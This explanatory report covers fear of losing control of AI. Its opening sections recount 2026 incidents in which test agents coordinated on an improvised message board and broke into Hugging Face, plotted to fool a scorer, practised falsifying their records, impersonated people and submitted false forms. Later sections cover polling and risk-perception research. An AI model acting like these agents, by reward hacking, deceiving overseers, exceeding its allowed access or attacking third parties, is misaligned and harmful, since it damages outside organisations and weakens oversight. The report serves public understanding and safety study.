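# Fear of losing control of AI: how the public, companies and governments respond

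## What is loss of control, and has it happened?

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For decades, mainly philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists discussed the idea, in relation to machines that nobody had yet built. In 2026 it became a practical concern for company boards, police departments and governments, after several AI developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

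A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in mid-2026. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running programs, fetching web pages or filling in forms. Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. A coding agent that works unattended for three days has more autonomy than one that asks before every command. Safeguards are technical and organisational measures that limit what a model will do or can reach. Some are built into the model through training. Others include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and sandboxes, which are computing environments with no intended route to the outside.

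### Three different fears

People who say that they fear losing control of AI can mean quite different things by it.

Some people use "loss of control" to mean misuse, which is harm that a person does with an AI system. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users, and surveillance systems built to find and monitor dissidents. In such cases a person remains in control of the AI, and the problem is who that person is.

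Others use "loss of control" to mean an agent exceeding its instructions. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls this overreach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with some form of deception. The typical case is a small one in which an agent gets around an obstacle in a way its user would have forbidden.

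The largest fear is loss of control in the fullest sense, in which a system is so far beyond human ability that no one could stop it, even after noticing what it was doing. Unlike misuse and overreach, this fear concerns possible future systems, so the evidence for or against it is indirect.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can be useless against another. A company worried about misuse checks who its customers are and blocks dangerous requests, but neither step helps when an agent overreaches in the company's own laboratory, where there is no hostile customer. Halting the training of new models might guard against a future system that nobody could stop, but it would not stop fraudsters from using a model already on sale. The categories do overlap. An agent that learns to break into computers unprompted could also do so at a criminal's request, and an act of overreach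 that nobody could reverse would be a loss of control.

Developers, outside evaluators and governments can all respond. A developer's board, its safety committee or a trust with power over the board may be able to hold a model back. Outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research examine models and incidents by agreement with the developer, and their main power is to publish what they find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law, and the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit, oversees AI development and safety. Legislatures can write binding rules, prosecutors can bring charges, and courts can order a company to stop or to pay.

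### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Most of the later reactions trace back to July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three investigators wrote after working at OpenAI's offices. Where either account attributes a belief or an aim to an agent, the evidence is mostly the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do next.

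OpenAI was running what it intended as a routine measurement on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack, and it proves success by retrieving a piece of hidden data called a "flag". To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products and gave some agents very large amounts of time and computation. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with one another. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public release, and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

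The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, according to METR. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves.

Warning signs had appeared over the previous two months. On 8 May an agent in a training run, stuck on a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open, tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent left a note in that service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time a team inside OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over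 the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day; staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see the significance of agents talking to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

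Tens of thousands of agents ran in the new round of tests. Late on 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible started another message board on the replacement service. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming or vetoing jobs. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

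On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data and then to run commands. They went from a foothold on one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that these included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

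The agents caused real but limited harm. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets), took credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. They tried to alter one repository through a draft change that never reached a release. They also misused an account at a storage provider that OpenAI does not name, and a container rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. A large share of the agents stopped all at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

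#### The apparent motive

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI classes their behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by some route other than doing the task, and says that they went looking for solutions online. METR reads the transcripts slightly differently. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack.

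METR also found that agents recognised, in their own reasoning, that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, because it might help the board's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Many were interested in falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though as far as METR could tell these were all small trials. The agents always said they meant to deceive the automated scorer, never a human reader, but METR notes that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

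OpenAI traces these habits to training. When it reviewed old training runs, it found, for example, an agent that had been rewarded after copying a hidden reference answer into its submission. Probing of off-limits infrastructure also became more common during one run that contributed to the research model. On this account, training had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles, and the impossible tasks presented many of them, so it attacked other companies without anyone having taught it to.

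#### The delay before detection

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. It said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data had leaked.

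On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own research systems led the company to the answer. Agents were gaining deeper access there too. Some, running on another internal model, had found material left behind by the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator rights. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company, and the two firms matched their evidence. By then, twelve days had passed since agents in the new round of tests first reached the internet, and nine since the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

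Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while mapping what it could do.

#### How far to trust the review

METR's review is the best independent evidence on the incident, but it was short and done on terms agreed with OpenAI. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on the premises. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and added one of its seven questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says it has marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It could not run the research model because OpenAI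 had restricted access to it.

The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught these agents making errors and say they cannot rule out that the agents deliberately deceived them. The counts of agents and messages seem fairly reliable because they come largely from the message board's records. The account of motives is less reliable because it depends more on which passages the analysing agents selected.

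### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had intended the exercises to target fictional companies inside a simulation, and it told the models that they had no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left an internet connection open, so the models did not need to break out of the environment to reach real systems.

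The three models responded differently to growing evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three cases. In all four of its runs, the model eventually noted in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that such an upload would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because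 it took a calendar date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first judged all this to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September its position had shifted, and its later assessment of the transcripts found two recurring faults in the models: biased reasoning, a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The second view fits the facts better, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real. SecurityWeek's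 *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that the first review had missed a batch of transcripts, including one of a break-in in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity challenges, and in 10 of the runs AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to KRDO. Mythos 5 accounted for most of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the human reviewers of a public software project to accept malicious code. It sent messages and files to real people, and when challenged about its conduct, it altered earlier records and considered starting again under a new name. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the tests gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately and ran it without cyber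 safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. Its researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's public reply, which KEYT carried, stressed that the conditions were permissive and that no model had escaped from a secure environment. Those points are fair, but permission to use the internet does not amount to permission to impersonate people on it.

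Less is public about a case at Meta. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, an overview from September, says that Meta's agents hacked a company after testers mistakenly gave them internet access, and that Meta has promised to publish more after investigating.

Further cases involve OpenAI's agents. They took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed in September (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Axadle's *Anthropic Discloses Fake Police Tip Among New Rogue AI Incidents* reports that OpenAI apologised the same month after an agent hacked an Australian health data portal, and calls this the first known case of an agent exploiting a government website. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions unplanned interactions between OpenAI's agents and the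 websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau. Too few details are public to distinguish intention from misconfiguration in these cases or to estimate the harm.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a set of milder incidents, some of them on government websites. They occurred during tests of everyday tasks, and Anthropic had deliberately allowed internet access in some of those tests. In one test, on 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 found a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not cover forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text for the exercise and was not trying to mislead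 anyone. The site's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's disclosure also describes an unreleased model that was given a practice version of a government form to complete. When the practice page failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the form on the real website instead, several times in the same evaluation. Anthropic did not name the agency. Separately, a State Department official said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one more in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). All 20 were incomplete and the department processed none of them, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went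 Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports. The practical damage was close to nil, but it is uncomfortable that the first batch of visa applications was submitted more than a year before anyone outside the company heard of it.

### Direct, constrain, stop

The definition of loss of control names three abilities, and people lost them to very different degrees in these cases.

They plainly failed to direct the agents. Under ExploitGym's instructions, each agent was to use only one specified flaw, but hundreds of agents spent days getting around that rule. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Claude's conduct in the simulated exercises is harder to classify, because the models' instructions included false information about where they were.

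Developers failed to constrain them for two different reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that developers have poor control over the places where they test frontier models without safeguards, and that the models are not escaping. That seems right for Anthropic and Meta, where nothing blocked the models' way out. It does not cover OpenAI's case, where agents defeated controls that the company had repaired only days earlier.

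People could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents in METR's transcripts noted that their credentials had failed, and some decided to wait or posted about it on the message board. OpenAI ended its evaluations and shut the research model down. Anthropic did not see any model copy itself out of its test environment or deliberately try to escape. None of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue involves an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. By this test, a loss of control in the fullest sense has not happened.

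That result depends heavily on the words "once they knew". OpenAI took twelve days to find out, and did so partly thanks to the victim. It also had trouble confirming that the shutdown was complete. It reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

Nearly all of these models were also running without the safeguards in the versions customers use. OpenAI says its production setup can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If so, the July events would be a poor guide to how products on sale behave. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own experiments after the incident, and METR's terms of reference excluded any assessment of safeguards.

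Any conclusion about a far more capable system has to be extrapolated from these events. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. In support of that reading, agents coordinated in large numbers, recognised that they were out of bounds and practised falsifying their records, all of which would be much more dangerous in a system that did them well. Against it, the agents seem to have been pursuing only a passing score, and they misjudged even how to get one. The most important question here is whether they would have done something much worse if it had looked useful for passing, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

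## How worried is the public, and what does it want done?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and most already thought so before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Few of them rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Nearly all recent polling covers the United States.

### Polls from September and October 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled, nationally representative panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers,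 according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did about competing with China.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll taken the same week, found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So misuse worries more Americans than loss of control does, although the question made people choose and many presumably fear both.

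A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

Other pollsters asked how likely disaster is. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of that and 26% a moderate one. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving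 people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%).

These figures are more consistent than they look, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be "very concerned" about it without calling the risk high or the outcome likely. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll therefore measures how many people take the possibility seriously, not how many expect it to happen.

Polls probably also overstate how many people hold the most extreme views. AI Impacts, a research project that compared AI polls from 2023, noted that three surveys had included the question of whether AI was already smarter than humans, and 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents agreed. It suggested that AI surveys may attract an unusual number of careless or eccentric answers. Some of the 17% who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may have been answering in this way.

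### What changed after July

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm. The share rose to 55% by March 2026, according to an earlier release, also titled Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 it was 53%. The whole increase came before the Hugging Face incident, and the small drop since March is within the margin of error.

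Polls about the speed of AI show no jump either. In January 2026, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In a poll from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said AI was advancing too fast. AP-NORC's September figure, 64%, is between the two. Because these pollsters used different samples and wording, a difference of a few points means little, but a large shift in opinion over the summer would probably have shown up.

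In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Three in four Democrats and Republicans alike said AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), and 86% believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

The summer's events may still have changed public opinion in ways these questions miss. People in the October poll rated hacking as the highest danger, ahead of job losses. The pollsters have published no earlier answer to compare this with, so it is unclear whether months of news about agents breaking into computers had raised that concern. The September polls also followed public warnings from current and former Anthropic employees, so even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to the incidents. On the available evidence, the companies and governments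 that acted after July were responding to worry that was already widespread, not to a sudden swing in public opinion.

### How wording changes the answer

Support for slowing AI down depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. Some questions give two opposing options, some include the status quo, and some attach a reason or a condition. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea, and *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives the exact wording. A poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, offered a choice between caution and competition with China. Quinnipiac offered four options in September, and El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full set of answers.

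| Source | Date of poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, on a Public First poll | 2023 | Accelerate, slow down or continue at about the same pace | 11% accelerate, 33% slow, 39% same pace |
| Axios, on the AI Policy Institute's poll | July 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow, 8% speed up |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
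| Fox News | December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | September 2026 | Pause development to mitigate risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| El Balad, on Quinnipiac's poll | September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up |

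In one of the two polls from 2023, 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI development, compared with 33% in the other. A middle option explains much of the gap. People with no strong view can choose "about the same pace" when a pollster offers it, but many of them will choose to slow down when the only alternative is speeding up.

Verasight's question also made a pause easy to accept, because it described the pause as temporary, attributed it to experts and stated the condition for ending it. Public First's version for Politico set a pause against simply continuing, and support was 19 points lower. The two questions differ too much to show that enthusiasm for a pause collapsed between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac's results from the same month as Politico's also count against a collapse, with 77% choosing either to stop or to slow down.

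These polls also didn't ask respondents whether they would support slowing down AI if it meant paying higher prices or losing a tool they use at work. Fox News mentioned China, and Quinnipiac asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but neither mentioned a personal loss. Support would probably be lower if they had, though we can't tell from these polls by how much.

### What warnings do to opinion

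Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination by automated systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their analysis plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The researchers then compared how much each group worried about different risks.

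Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that people can only worry about so much, so that a new fear must displace an old one. It leaves open whether months of coverage would reduce concern about present harms, and whether politicians, whose time is limited, get distracted.

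The polls from autumn 2026 fit these results. After weeks of prominent warnings about human survival, Americans in the ABC News poll were still about twice as likely to see a high risk of job losses as a high risk of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC survey, brought up *The Terminator* but told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

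### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans place similar importance on keeping people in control of AI but differ on how fast it should develop. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties made human control a high priority, but 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of those on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% of those on the right.

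The partisan gap over AI's speed may be recent. In a poll for the Economist that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Since then President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. A change of pollster could also account for part of the difference. But Fox News had already found in January that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast".

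Polls conflict on whether younger or older adults are more cautious about the pace of AI. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that in September 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll from a year earlier, in which 91% of baby boomers preferred that companies get AI right even if progress slowed, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

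The same apparent reversal between age groups appears in Fox News polling within six weeks. In December 2025, its youngest voters were more likely than its oldest to support slower development. In January 2026, its oldest voters were more likely to say that AI was moving too fast. The December question was about developing AI and mentioned China, while the January question was about using it. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, so they may be comfortable with the tools they have and still wary of what companies build next.

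Pollsters find more consistently that young people expect worse results from AI than older people do. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 people about AI's impact on the country. Among those aged 18 to 29, 53% expected a negative impact and 9% a positive one. Among those 65 and over, the figures were 32% and 21%.

In the same survey, heavy users of AI were less negative (34%) than light users (47%) or non-users (46%). Young people use AI more but are still more negative about it, so unfamiliarity does not explain their pessimism. Fear for their careers may be part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job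 losses.

### Trust in companies and governments

In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% said they had some, 29% not much and 45% none. Distrust was also high in 2023, when 82% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

Many people distrust the government on AI as well as the companies. In January, 63% of voters told Fox News that they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. AP-NORC found in September that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said that neither could be trusted.

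Even so, people want the government to do more. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think it has done too little to regulate AI. When Fox News asked in December who should oversee AI, voters split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). The industry's lead is odd, given how little people trust its leaders. Since there is no institution that most people trust, some voters may have chosen the one they think understands AI.

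Lack of faith in government to regulate AI is far from universal, although the available international figures are from 2023. Axios reports that 71% of people in a 17-country survey by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, considered AI regulation necessary. Confidence that the government could regulate AI ranged from 86% in China and 70% in India to 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. In a separate survey, 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. Americans' support for regulation is therefore fairly typical, but the KPMG survey predates the incidents of 2026, so it doesn't show how people elsewhere reacted to them.

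### Worry and votes

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name it.

The title of Jain's piece says that these voters don't care, which overstates the poll results. A list of two issues leaves little room for AI once a voter has named the cost of living, and a person may see no point in voting over a danger that no candidate offers to reduce. Some people had probably never considered the question of extinction before the pollster called. In that case, they believe the answer they gave, but too weakly to act on it.

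The November 2026 midterm elections followed the summer's incidents and the autumn's warnings. AI played a part in them mainly through data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In CBS News' exit poll, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but the economy was the top issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities opposed having one built in their community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate state. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centers central to their campaigns.

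It is hard to say how much of this was fear of AI itself. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data center for their reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the poll offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose fear of the technology. The exit poll suggests a link, because voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centers. Opposition did not necessarily decide votes, either. Most opponents backed Democrats, but most Republicans also disliked the idea of a local data center and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

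### What people would support

Independent checking is the most popular remedy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to safety-test AI systems before release, while only 16% would let each company write its own rules. These results are consistent with public distrust of both the companies and politicians.

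Most people also want development to slow down, but they don't want to give up on the technology. According to El Balad, 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents said safety should come before staying ahead in the race to innovate, while 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China. Those answers are compatible if everyone slows down together but conflict if only American companies do, which is the kind of slowdown Trump argues against.

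Human control has the broadest support across parties, partly because it can mean so many things. Safety researchers use it to mean being able to stop a system that resists, but many respondents may be thinking of human oversight of decisions that affect their own lives. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole. When Quinnipiac asked in March how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human, 81% wanted both and only 3% wanted the AI alone. A law requiring a person to approve important decisions would satisfy this demand, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

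None of these polls shows a majority for a permanent ban. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% chose the strictest option, which was a halt only until developers' systems could be evaluated for safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, found support for a pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Such a pause could last a few months or, if nobody can prove safety, become a ban in practice. Someone would have to decide how much proof is enough, with little guidance from public opinion.

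## How does fear of a technology turn into a restriction?

Widespread worry about a technology does not by itself produce a rule. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in the spring of 2026, but many companies and governments acted only after the attack on Hugging Face that July. Psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars have between them explained why some hazards frighten people, how fear spreads, when officials take it up and what they stand to gain by acting. They mostly studied older hazards, such as nuclear power and oil spills.

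### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues tried to find out why people fear some technologies far more than the number of deaths seems to justify. *Rating the Risks* describes how volunteers ranked 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power, by the risk of death each posed. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. The volunteers were three groups of lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, students and members of a business club) and a group of risk experts.

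The experts' scores closely tracked the estimated annual deaths from each activity, while the lay groups' scores tracked them only loosely. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest. Fear of a disaster seems to explain much of that rating. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government-sponsored safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer.

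Participants then rated every item on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and how far a person can avoid harm through skill or care. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

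Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying such overlaps, and found two. The first, "dread risk", is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level. The second, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine scales.

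The theory predicts that people will fear a technology with this profile more than its record of harm would suggest. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers fits the profile well because it is new, few people understand it, and its victims did not choose the risk. But the theory also seems to predict that people will fear loss of control more than misuse, and Quinnipiac's September poll found the reverse. Respondents may have thought misuse more likely.

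Later studies support the broad finding more than the exact pair of dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings for 1,004 risks, including AI. The nine scales accounted for about 82% of the variation in average risk ratings. One dimension, close to dread, accounted for most of this, and the "unknown" dimension did not clearly reappear. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people and found both dimensions in the averages but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that for half of the risks it examined, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. If that holds for AI, people could worry about a system that nobody can control even when they don't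 expect it to kill anyone.

#### From fear to a wish for restriction

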